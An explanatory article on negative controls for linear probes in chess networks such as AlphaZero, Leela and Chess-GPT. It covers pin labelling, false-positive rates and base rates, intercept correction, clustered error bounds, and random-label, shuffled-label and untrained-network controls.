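# Negative controls for linear probes in chess models

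## Chess networks, linear probes and negative controls

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property of an input from a neural network's internal numbers. In chess, the input is a position, and the property, or feature, might be that a piece is pinned, that a knight forks two pieces, or that a player still has both bishops. A good score means that something in the network varies with the feature, but doesn't show what it is. Researchers can narrow the possibilities with a negative control, in which they run the probe on positions that lack the feature and count how often it reports the feature anyway. The most informative of these positions are those that look as if they have the feature.

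### What goes into a chess network and what comes out

DeepMind trained AlphaZero purely on games against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the network's input as a stack of 8-by-8 grids. Twelve binary grids mark where each side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand. Other grids encode castling rights, repetitions, the side to move and two move counters. The stack also includes the seven preceding board positions, for a total of 119 grids. The network outputs a probability for each possible move, called the policy, and a single number for the expected result of the game, called the value. During play, a tree search calls the network many times per move. McGrath and colleagues probed the network without this search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing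 Neural Network*, also left search aside and studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

Other networks take text as input. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studies a transformer with 270 million parameters whose input is a FEN string, the standard one-line notation for a position. Chess-GPT learned only from the ordered moves of games, according to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026). The input format affects how much a probe result shows. AlphaZero's input already contains "a rook stands on e1" as a single number, so a probe that finds the rook shows very little, whereas Chess-GPT has to compute the rook's position from the moves.

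The network computes in layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's list of numbers into a new list, whose numbers are called the layer's activations. The main body of AlphaZero's network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each, or 256 for every square of the board. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and also keeps a separate vector, or list of numbers, for each of the 64 squares. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) use the same design for the family of chess transformers in *Chessformer*, and argue that it suits interpretation because a researcher can assign an activation to a particular square.

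Assigning activations to squares is partly a convention. McGrath and colleagues caution that the AlphaZero architecture favours a match between the activations at a square and the pieces around it, but does not enforce one. Still, a researcher can train a probe on all the activations to detect whether any piece on the board is pinned, or on one square's vector to detect whether the piece on that square is pinned. The two probes need different negatives. For the second, every unpinned piece on a board with a pin elsewhere is already a negative case.

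### The probe

To build a probe, a researcher leaves the network's own weights alone, shows it a few thousand or a hundred thousand positions, and records the activations *z* at one layer. Each position gets a label, 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The probe is then the formula

p = σ(w · z + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *w* holds one weight per activation, and *w · z* is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights. The term *b* shifts this sum, and the sigmoid function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to bring *p* close to 1 on positions with the feature and close to 0 on the others. McGrath and colleagues minimised the squared difference between *p* and the label, plus a penalty on the size of the weights that pushes many of them to zero. Without such a penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit chance patterns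 in the training positions.

The probe gives a positive result when *p* is above a chosen threshold. The usual threshold is 0.5, which *p* exceeds whenever *w · z + b* is above zero. Raising the threshold removes some false alarms but also misses some real cases. A claim about false alarms therefore means little unless the researcher fixed the threshold beforehand.

The score that matters is the one on held-out positions, which the probe did not train on. McGrath and colleagues took every position from 100,000 randomly chosen games in a large archive, removed duplicates, and sampled training, validation and test sets from the rest. For yes-or-no features, they balanced the data so that half the positions had the feature, which left between 50,363 and 100,000 training positions per feature. They sampled positions rather than whole games, so two positions one move apart can fall in different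 sets, and a pin that lasts several moves can appear in both the training and test sets. A held-out test can detect a probe that has memorised individual positions, but even with a cleaner split it cannot detect one that relies on a cue that accompanies the feature in both the training and test data.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Adam Karvonen uses a linear probe on Chess-GPT to sort each square into one of 13 states: empty, or one of the twelve kinds of piece. Karvonen gives the usual reason for keeping the probe simple. The board is not a linear function of the move list, and a linear probe has little capacity of its own, so if it recovers the board, the network must have done most of the computation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues take high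 accuracy to mean only that the property is decodable from the activations, and stress that later layers may never use it. McGrath and colleagues likewise say that their own probes measure correlation, not causation.

### Labels from a rule: the absolute pin

Probing was first widely used on language models, where someone has to annotate words and sentences before a probe can learn from them. In chess, a short program can do the labelling. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes the network's input and returns a number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 such functions, including ones for pins and forks, and took more from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*,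 Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) likewise used hand-written rules to check what individual features inside Leela respond to.

The running example is the absolute pin. A piece is under an absolute pin if it may not leave the line between its own king and an enemy bishop, rook or queen, because leaving would expose the king to capture. In a relative pin, the piece behind is something other than the king, usually the queen, and moving the front piece is legal but exposes the one behind it to capture. The absolute pin is the better test case because the rules of chess define it without any judgement about what the pieces are worth. A knight under an absolute pin cannot move at all, but a rook pinned along a file may move up and down the file and may even capture the piece that pins it. The tutorial site Coddy wrongly says that no piece under an absolute pin can move.

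Pins can be found exactly by checking each of the eight lines that run outwards from the king. The first piece on a line is pinned if and only if it belongs to the king's own side and the next piece beyond it is an enemy queen, an enemy rook on a rank or file, or an enemy bishop on a diagonal.

Less careful labelling rules make errors that would spoil a negative control. For example, a researcher might use the python-chess library's function for checking whether a move would leave the mover's king in check, and label a piece as pinned if any of its moves would do so. When the king is already in check, this rule would label most of the army as pinned, because most moves by other pieces leave the king in check. It would also miss a pawn that is pinned on a diagonal and blocked in front, since such a pawn may have no move to test. The researcher would then count some of the probe's correct answers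 as errors. Board orientation can also cause mistakes. AlphaZero and Chessformer both turn the board towards the player to move, so it is safer to label pieces as "own" and "opposing" than as White and Black.

### How a probe can score well on the wrong thing

Even when the label is exact, a probe may detect something that only correlates with it. Every position with an absolute pin also has an enemy bishop, rook or queen on a line with the king, and most positions without a pin may well lack that arrangement. Suppose one in ten positions without a pin has it. A probe that detected only this arrangement would catch every pin and misclassify a tenth of the negatives. Its accuracy on balanced data would be 95 per cent, even though it ignored the piece between the attacker and the king, which a pin requires.

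Subtler cues also help predict a pin. A pin needs an enemy bishop, rook or queen, so it never occurs once only kings, knights and pawns remain, and a crowded middlegame offers far more chances for one than a bare endgame. Using the number of pieces on the board to predict pins therefore works better than guessing. A trained probe can add up several such cues, each weak by itself, and training rewards it for doing so.

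McGrath and colleagues found this kind of entanglement in the data when they correlated single activations in AlphaZero's first layer with the pieces on the board. One activation responded to a row of pieces on d3, e3 and f3 with empty squares in front of them. Because it is in the first layer, it should depend only on the squares around e4. Yet it also correlated with rooks in the corners a1 and a8, because that arrangement occurs mostly in certain openings, when the rooks have not yet moved. Someone who saw only the correlation could have mistaken the activation for a detector of unmoved rooks.

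The problem is also familiar outside chess. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies probes meant to predict from a language model's activations whether the model will answer a question correctly. If the test set mixes easy questions about the years covered by the training data with questions about later events, "correct" and "early" are nearly the same label, and the probe can succeed by detecting the date. The paper's remedy was to add obscure questions about the earlier years, which the model still gets wrong. The chess equivalent is to add positions in which a rook faces the king but nothing is pinned.

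### Four outcomes and the rates drawn from them

A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error, and a negative control concerns only one of them. A yes-or-no probe has four possible outcomes. On a position that has the feature, it can fire (a hit) or stay silent (a miss). On a position without the feature, it can fire (a false alarm) or stay silent (a correct silence). The counts below are invented for a pin probe tested on 1,000 positions.

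| | Probe fires | Probe stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A piece is pinned (200 positions) | 180 hits | 20 misses |
| No piece is pinned (800 positions) | 80 false alarms | 720 correct silences |

The false-positive rate is the share of negative positions on which the probe fires, here 80 out of 800, or 10 per cent. Recall is the share of positive positions on which it fires, 180 out of 200, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of its firings that are on positive positions, 180 out of 260, or about 69 per cent. Prevalence is the share of all positions that are positive, here 20 per cent. The false-positive rate and recall each use one row of the table, but precision uses both, so it changes with prevalence even when the probe stays the same.

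### Negative controls

The idea of a negative control comes from the laboratory. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) traces its use in epidemiology to experimenters who repeat a test without a key ingredient. If the effect still appears, something other than the ingredient must be producing it. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming a protective film. Some wells on the plate get no compound and serve as negative controls, where the film should grow unhindered. Others serve as positive controls and get an antibiotic known to stop the film completely. If either set of controls gives an unexpected result, the results for the new compounds are suspect too.

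Hunter and colleagues also point out that researchers use the term loosely. It can mean a group without treatment, a group with the standard treatment, or a separate population that should give no response. Positions without a pin are the last kind. A study also needs positions with an undisputed pin as positive controls, because a probe that never fires produces no false positives.

Not every case without the ingredient makes a valid control. In the definition that Bots and colleagues adopt for detecting bias, a negative control must have no causal link to the thing under study but be open to the same biases as the real test. A board with only two kings meets the first condition and fails the second. It has no pin, but it also has no rook facing the king and no crowd of pieces, so a negative result on it rules out none of the rival explanations. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), on false positives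 in AI-assisted science, similarly requires the control to match everything that could drive the result except the claim itself, and adds that it must pass through the whole analysis. If a researcher tries 20 layers and reports the best, the control has to go through the same selection. In the table above, all 80 false alarms might fall on 100 negatives in which a rook, bishop or queen lines up with the king. The overall false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would then hide a rate of 80 per cent on the positions that matter most.

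A probe's failure to fire can also be misleading. *Negative controls*, an article on epidemiological method, notes that a result near zero may come from two opposing biases. A chess probe could fail to fire on an endgame position with a rook facing the king because the near-empty board lowers its output as much as the rook raises it. The same rook in a middlegame might make the probe fire.

The discussion so far concerns whether the probe gives a negative result when the feature is absent. A separate question is whether the probe's score depends on the network at all. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without a comparison, for example with the same kind of probe trained on random labels or on the activations of an untrained network. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting test questions that have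 leaked into a model's training data, sets two baselines to beat. One is a task with random labels, and the other is the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

A probe can pass one control and fail the other. Suppose a probe meant to detect pins instead detects whether a rook, bishop or queen faces the king. It would score much better than a probe trained on random labels, because it has learned a real regularity and random labels contain none. But it would also fire on nearly every position where such a piece lines up with the king and no piece is pinned.

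## What a false-positive rate can and cannot show

A probe with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong most of the times it fires if the feature is rare, because precision depends on prevalence.

### Rare features and false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of the positions in ordinary games contain an absolute pin, and that the probe has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Out of 10,000 positions, 200 then contain a pin, and the probe fires on 190 of them. It also fires on 490 of the 9,800 others. Only 190 of its 680 firings are correct, so its precision is about 28 per cent. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula:

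precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. With the assumed values, this comes to 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049).

On a balanced test set, the same probe would have 95 per cent accuracy and 95 per cent precision, so the balanced result would not show the problem. Accuracy on natural positions doesn't show it either, because it is still 95 per cent, and a probe that never fired would reach 98 per cent.

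*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) calls the neglect of prevalence the base-rate fallacy and credits the name to a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel. It also notes that summaries based on the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, do not change with prevalence. A probe can therefore have an excellent ROC curve even when most of its firings are wrong. In image detection, *Fusion Under Component Failure* puts the precision of an ensemble of detectors at 0.13 when one image in 100 is synthetic, compared with 0.57 for a single detector whose false-positive rate is 9.4 times lower.

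At the assumed prevalence and recall, the pin probe would need a false-positive rate of about 0.2 per cent for nine in ten of its firings to be correct. A probe that examines one piece at a time would need an even lower rate, because pins are rarer per piece than per position. If each position with a pin has one pinned piece, and the average board has 20 pieces, only one piece in 1,000 is pinned. A recall of 95 per cent with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent then gives a precision below 2 per cent.

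A probe with low precision can still support some claims. If it fires on 95 per cent of pins and 5 per cent of other positions, that is strong evidence that the activations vary with pins, however rare pins are. Precision matters when a researcher concludes from a single firing that the network has registered a pin. The conversion also works in reverse, so a reader who knows the prevalence can derive a false-positive rate from the precision and recall that Lin and colleagues report for features in Leela.

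### From balanced to natural positions

Many probes learn from balanced data, as those of McGrath and colleagues did, and so their outputs are too high for natural positions. If the probe is well calibrated on balanced data, then *w · z + b* is the logarithm of the odds that the position has a pin. By Bayes' rule, these odds are the product of two factors. One is how much more common the activations *z* are among pinned positions than among unpinned ones, and the other is the odds of a pin before anyone looks at *z*. In balanced data, the prior odds are 1. At a prevalence of 2 per cent, they are 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. Since taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, only the intercept *b* has to change:

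b(natural) = b(balanced) + ln(0.02 / 0.98) ≈ b(balanced) − 3.9

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give an intercept correction for any mixture of positives and negatives. If positives make up a share ȳ of the sample and τ of the population, the researcher subtracts ln[((1 − τ)/τ) · (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))] from the intercept. They were studying wars, which occurred in only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries. To avoid collecting data on hundreds of thousands of peaceful cases, they recommend keeping all the wars and a random sample of the rest, then correcting the intercept. Balanced training is therefore sensible, as long as the uncorrected outputs are not read as probabilities in the population.

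The correction lowers an output of 0.5 on the balanced scale to 0.02, and an output of 0.9 to about 0.16. A position needs a balanced output above 0.98 to pass 0.5 after the correction. The correction does not change the weights *w* or the order in which the probe ranks positions, so it has the same effect as raising the threshold.

All this assumes that pinned positions in the training data resemble those in natural games, that unpinned positions do too, and that only the proportions differ. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) calls such a change a prior probability shift and names resampling to balance the classes as a frequent cause. King and Zeng show that the assumption can easily fail when a researcher takes liver-cancer patients from a hospital and healthy people from the general population, because the two groups also differ in their inclination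 to see a doctor. As one remedy, they suggest taking the healthy group from people who had the same test and turned out not to have the disease. A chess researcher would make the same mistake by taking pins from a puzzle collection and unpinned positions from ordinary games. Puzzles usually contain a winning tactic, and changing *b* does not remove that difference.

Artificial examples can break the assumption too. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested the correction on models built from decision trees, after balancing the data with synthetic examples of the rare class. With the correction, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Refitting the outputs on real held-out data reduced it to 0.026. A probe trained on constructed chess positions would probably need similar refitting, using a labelled sample of natural positions to set its intercept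 and threshold.

Even with random sampling, the correction is exact only if the log-odds are a weighted sum of the activations. If they are not, King and Zeng note that weighting the training examples can work better, provided the sample is large. At 2 per cent prevalence, each pinned position in a balanced set would get a weight of 0.04 and each unpinned one 1.96. The probe is then fitted to the natural mixture from the start, and its weights *w* may change as well as its intercept.

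### One average over many kinds of negative

The overall false-positive rate is an average of the rates on each kind of negative, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose that look-alikes, such as positions in which a rook faces the king but pins nothing, make up 0.5 per cent of the negatives, and that the probe fires on 60 per cent of them and on 1 per cent of all other negatives.

| Kind of negative | Number in 10,000 | False-positive rate | False alarms |
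|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| All others | 9,950 | 1% | about 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.3% | about 130 |

The probe gets most look-alikes wrong, yet its overall false-positive rate of 1.3 per cent looks excellent. Look-alikes barely affect that rate, which would be 1.0 per cent if the probe fired on none of them and 1.5 per cent if it fired on all of them. A test on randomly chosen negatives can therefore hardly distinguish a probe that has learned to detect pins from one that has learned to detect "a rook faces the king".

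Measurements from an unrelated task show the same pattern. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) tests programs that decide whether two company names belong to the same corporate group. A method that compares three-letter sequences gave false positives on 0.0 per cent of random pairs, but on 4.6 per cent of pairs that share a distinctive word. In practice such a program mostly compares names that already look alike, so the rate on random pairs measures its performance on cases that rarely arise.

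A researcher should report the false-positive rate for each kind of negative, and define the kinds by written rules before running the test. Otherwise, it is easy to choose groups afterwards so that every rate looks acceptable. Readers can also use the separate rates to calculate the overall rate for another collection of positions, such as endgames or blitz games, as long as the rate within each kind stays the same. They cannot recover the separate rates from the overall rate alone. Belinkov observed in 2021 that researchers had not studied well how a probing dataset's composition affects the score.

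### How many negatives, from how many games

A probe can produce no false positives in a test and still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* independent negatives is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *f* gives a 95 per cent upper bound of roughly 3/*n*, or about 1 per cent for 300 negatives. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, recommends this rule for samples above 30. It warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a trial recorded no adverse events, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harm.

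A low false-positive rate can hide errors on look-alike chess positions if the test contained few of them. If look-alikes make up 0.5 per cent of negatives, as assumed here, 300 random negatives will include one or two on average. A probe that fires on 60 per cent of look-alikes and on no other negatives then has about a 40 per cent chance of passing all 300 without a false alarm. To bound the false-positive rate on look-alikes at 1 per cent, the researcher needs 300 look-alikes on which the probe does not fire. Finding that many by random sampling would take some 60,000 negatives, so searching for look-alikes or constructing them takes far less work.

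When there are some false alarms, the usual margin of error applies. A rate of 10 per cent on 800 negatives has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 12 per cent, and a rate of 80 per cent on 100 look-alikes has an interval of about 72 to 88 per cent. These intervals hold only if the positions are independent. Positions from the same game are not independent; for example, a rook that faces the king for ten moves produces twenty nearly identical tests.

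*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) deals with the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions may refer to one passage. Accounting for this grouping made the standard errors up to three times larger. A threefold increase is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent questions. In the extreme case, where all answers within a group agree, each group counts as a single observation. If a probe fired on none of 300 negatives, ten from each of 30 games, the upper bound on its false-positive rate in that case would be 3/30, or 10 per cent, instead of 3/300, or 1 per cent.

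The cluster bootstrap is a robust way to calculate an interval for the false-positive rate when several negatives come from the same game. *Randomized Controlled Trials without Data Retention* (2021) describes it as resampling whole clusters with replacement, not individual records. For a chess probe, the researcher draws as many games as the test set contains, allowing repeats, and takes all the negatives from each game drawn. The false-positive rate on those negatives is one bootstrap result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Look-alikes made by editing the same original position also belong in one cluster.

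The bootstrap fails when there are no false alarms, because every resample also has none and the interval has zero width. The 3/*n* rule still works if *n* is the number of games, and it gives an upper bound on the share of games with any false alarm. If each game contributes the same number of positions, the false-alarm rate per position cannot be higher than that share.

### Finding the cause of a false alarm

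A false alarm means that the probe's output differs from the label, but the label may be wrong. If the labelling rule misses one pin in ten, 20 of the 200 pins in the example with 10,000 positions would be labelled as negatives. The probe would correctly fire on 19 of them, and these would be counted as false alarms. They would matter little beside 490 genuine false alarms, but would be the majority for a probe with only ten genuine ones. Label errors therefore matter more for better probes. A researcher can check for them by relabelling the false alarms with a second, independently written rule. For a pin, a program can remove each piece other than the king in turn and check whether an enemy bishop, rook or queen that did not attack that piece's king before now does.

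The threshold may also be too low, especially if the researcher trained the probe on balanced data and never adjusted the threshold. Then false alarms have outputs just above the threshold, and raising it removes most of them with little loss of recall. The researcher should choose the new threshold on separate positions. The researcher can also test the probe without a threshold, by repeatedly picking a pinned position and a look-alike at random and counting how often the pinned one has the higher output. If it nearly always does, the probe distinguishes the two and the threshold was the problem, but if it does so only about half the time, changing the threshold won't help.

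Negative controls exist mainly to catch false positives caused by a correlated property, such as a crowded board. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) study a common kind of linear classifier, one that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. They prove that this classifier gives weight to a correlated property even when the feature's own signal in the activations separates the classes perfectly, provided the property also predicts the label for the examples nearest the boundary.

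A made-up case with two activations shows why. The first measures pins, and the second measures how crowded the board is. The training set has pinned positions at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and unpinned ones at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first activation alone classifies all four correctly, but the nearest examples are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. If the probe adds the two activations, all four examples are about 1.4 from the boundary, so training selects the sum. For an unpinned position on a very crowded board, at (−1, 2), the sum is 1 and the probe fires, although the first activation alone would classify the position correctly. Kumar and colleagues add that, on separable data and under mild conditions, logistic training approaches the same boundary if it runs long enough.

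To test whether a probe responds to a correlated property, the researcher compares negatives that have the property with negatives that lack it but are otherwise as similar as possible. If the probe fires on 60 per cent of positions without a pin in which a rook faces the king, and on 1 per cent of those with the same number of pieces but no such rook, the rook is the likely cause of the false positives. If the piece counts were not matched, the difference could come from crowding, because rooks face kings more often on crowded boards.

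Sometimes the probe has picked up a broader concept that includes the feature. A probe for absolute pins might also fire on relative pins, because in both cases a piece shields something valuable. The false alarms then share a pattern that a chess player would recognise. To test this, the researcher can write a rule for the broader concept and relabel the positions. If precision rises sharply and recall does not fall much, "pin of any kind" is a better name for what the probe detects. The test needs fresh positions, because a rule written to fit one set of false alarms will fit that set well.

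Finally, the underlying signal may be graded. A pin is either there or not, but a network that chooses moves could well have activations that rise as a pin becomes likely, for instance when a rook can reach the right file on the next move. This is realistic because Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead in Leela. To test for a graded signal, a researcher can sort the negatives by how many moves it would take to create a pin and plot the average of *w · z + b* for each group. A steady decline as the number of moves increases suggests a graded signal. A correlated property is more likely if the average is just as high when a rook faces the king across three pieces as when a rook is one move from creating a pin.

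More than one of these explanations can apply. A probe may respond to pieces that are almost pinned and also have a threshold that is too low. The labels and the threshold are worth checking first because neither check requires new positions.

### Low rates, high rates and the network itself

A false-positive rate under 1 per cent on hundreds of independent look-alikes rules out the rival properties those look-alikes contained. Like any probe score, though, it does not show that the network uses the signal to choose moves.

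Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gives an example from a language model. The prompt asks for the capital of the country where a certain city lies, without naming the country. From layer 12 onwards, a probe at the prompt's last token identifies the country with an accuracy between 0.92 and 1.00. But when Merin replaced the model's whole state at that token with the state from a different prompt, the answer did not change, so the model was not using the country information there. Only a similar intervention on a chess network's activations can show whether the network uses a feature that a probe can read.

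A high false-positive rate on look-alikes shows only that one probe, trained on one set of positions, does not separate them from pins. Another probe might do so. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained the same kind of classifier on language-model activations with and without matched negatives. Adding the matched negatives cut the median false-positive rate on look-alikes from 95 to 11 per cent, so the activations already contained the information needed to make the distinction.

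More ordinary training data may not be enough for a probe to find information that is present. Merin tested whether a digit from a question is still readable at the end of the prompt. Ordinary probes reached at most 0.52 accuracy, even after about 45,000 training questions. Merin then made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit, and subtracted their average activations to remove everything the copies shared. A probe trained on what was left reached between 0.79 and 0.96 accuracy on the same test questions. The method needs all ten copies, so it shows that the digit is present but can't be used to read it from a single new question.

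The equivalent in chess would be a set of positions that differ in one piece, with a pin in some and not in others. A probe that told them apart might be detecting where the changed piece stands rather than the pin, because Merin also found that every word or digit varied in this way left a trace.

A high false-positive rate on look-alikes is evidence against the claim that the probe's weighted sum is a signal for pins. The claim that pins are "absent from the activations" is stronger. The board determines every pin, so any layer from which the full board can be recovered contains enough information to find them all, as AlphaZero's input does. A sufficiently complex probe could work out the pins from that information, but then the probe would be doing the computation instead of the chess model.

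## Controls that change the labels, the weights or the input

The most commonly reported controls compare the probe's score with that of a second probe of the same design, trained on random labels, on the activations of an untrained network, or on the board encoding itself. These comparisons can show that a good score depends on something the network has learned. But because they reuse the original kinds of position, they don't test whether the probe also fires on positions that only resemble the ones it should detect.

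### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to learn. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word in English sentences from the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time. The real task has 45 possible tags. They built the control task as follows:

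1. List every distinct word in the vocabulary.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, with common tags drawn more often.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags, and score it on held-out sentences.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Memorising works even on held-out sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

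selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, and the difference, 26.0, is its selectivity. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the network could learn meaningless labels almost as well as real ones, its 97.3 per cent is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes grammar than the linear probe's 97.2. Hewitt and Liang also tried to make the network less able to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular remedy, left selectivity at 4.1.

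A chess version needs a recurring unit to replace the word. Whole positions rarely recur after the opening, so if each position had a random label, a probe could memorise nothing that helps in new games, and even a very powerful probe would score at chance on them. Pairs of a piece and a square do recur. For a probe that reads one square's vector in Leela and reports whether the piece there is pinned, a researcher could assign a random label to each of the about 600 pairs of a pinnable piece and a square, so that a knight on c3 always counts as pinned and a knight on f3 never does.

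A high score on this task would mean that the probe can recognise a piece and its square and memorise a label for each pair. This ability could also help it detect real pins. A bishop on b4 often pins a knight on c3 to a king on e1, so a probe that had only memorised that knights on c3 are often pinned would do better than guessing.

### Objections to the control task

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need baselines but object to the control task. In real language, a word's part of speech can depend on the sentence ("love" can be a noun or a verb). In the control task each word has a single tag, so a look-up table with no trained weights is the best possible solution. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to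 penalise memorising, since learning a language involves memorising its words. Memorising could matter for chess probes too. If a network stores information about knights on c3 separately from information about knights on f3, a probe that can't memorise would miss some of it.

More fundamentally, they object to distinguishing a probe that reads a feature from one that learns it. They define the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between the activations and the label, or how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label. Apart from sampling error, any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, a researcher should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, and ignore its selectivity.

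Which side is right depends on the claim. The most accurate probe is best for testing whether the activations contain enough information to find pins, but that claim is nearly trivial for a network like Leela, which receives the whole board. If the claim is that a simple weighted sum of activations signals a pin, the probe's capacity matters, and a random-label control is a reasonable way to check it.

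Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a different problem when they applied the control task to GPT-2, a 12-layer language model. They tested a linear probe, a small neural network and a method they call prompting, which adds trained vectors in front of the input so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
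|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 35.76 |
| Small neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 7.66 |

On an untrained GPT-2, prompting barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which would score 6.58 per cent, even though it has the lowest selectivity, which should mean that it does the most learning of its own. Accuracy on random tags was lower on the untrained network than on the trained one for all three methods. It would have been the same on both if it measured only a method's own capacity, so it must also depend on how easily a probe can recognise each word from the activations.

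This matters most when a researcher compares selectivity across layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 per cent against 97.2), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer and that probes there rely on this. In a chess network, selectivity could likewise rise from one layer to the next because piece placement becomes harder to read, even if pins become no easier.

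### Shuffling labels within groups

A random-label task measures whether a probe could memorise a shortcut, but not how much the shortcut helps on the real task. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use a variant that measures how much it helps. They study language models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering. They transplant the activations from one point in the chain into a run in which the model must answer at once, and record whether the answer is correct. Their linear probe predicts this outcome from the activations alone.

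Transplants from early in the chain succeed more often than later ones, so the probe could score well just by detecting position in the chain. Position is a nuisance variable because it helps predict the label but isn't what the researchers want to measure. For the control, Mehrafarin and Konstas keep the real labels but shuffle them among activations from the same position in different chains. This preserves each position's success rate and removes every other link between activations and labels.

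The probes are scored by AUROC, the share of random positive-negative pairs in which the positive case gets the higher output, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over 25 tasks, the real probes reached 0.836 on Llama 3.1 8B, and the probes trained on shuffled labels reached 0.552. Position in the chain therefore accounts for little of the score. A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's, with one random label for each position, gave 0.615, so the probes could memorise arbitrary labels for positions better than they could use the real success rates.

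For pins, the obvious nuisance variables are material and move number. The procedure carries over directly:

1. Split the positions into training and test sets by whole games.
2. Within each set, group the positions that have the same material and the same move number.
3. Shuffle the pin labels within each group.
4. Train a second probe on the shuffled labels with the same settings, and score it on the shuffled test labels.

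If 30 per cent of the positions in one group have a pin, 30 per cent still carry the label after the shuffle, but the labelled boards are now chosen at random. The second probe's score then shows how well a probe can score using only material and move number.

If groups must match exactly on material and move number, many will hold a single position, whose label shuffling can't change. These unchanged labels raise the second probe's score and make the real probe look worse than it is. Very broad groups make the real probe look better than it is. In a group that spans moves 10 to 40, for example, shuffling also destroys the link between pins and crowding, so detecting crowding within the group doesn't raise the second probe's score. Bands of a few moves, combined with rough material classes, are a sensible compromise. A researcher can check the result by trying narrower and wider bands.

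### Untrained weights

A second common control keeps the labels but applies the probe to an untrained copy of the network, whose weights are random. This shows how well a probe can do after an arbitrary computation on the same input.

Chess-GPT is a good subject for this control because its input is only the text of the moves. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* tests 8-layer and 16-layer versions. Karvonen trained a separate probe for each layer and square to classify the square into one of 13 possible states, using 10,000 games for training and another 10,000 for testing. The best probes classified 99.1 per cent of squares correctly in the 8-layer version and 99.6 per cent in the 16-layer one. Probes on untrained copies classified 75.0 and 74.7 per cent correctly.

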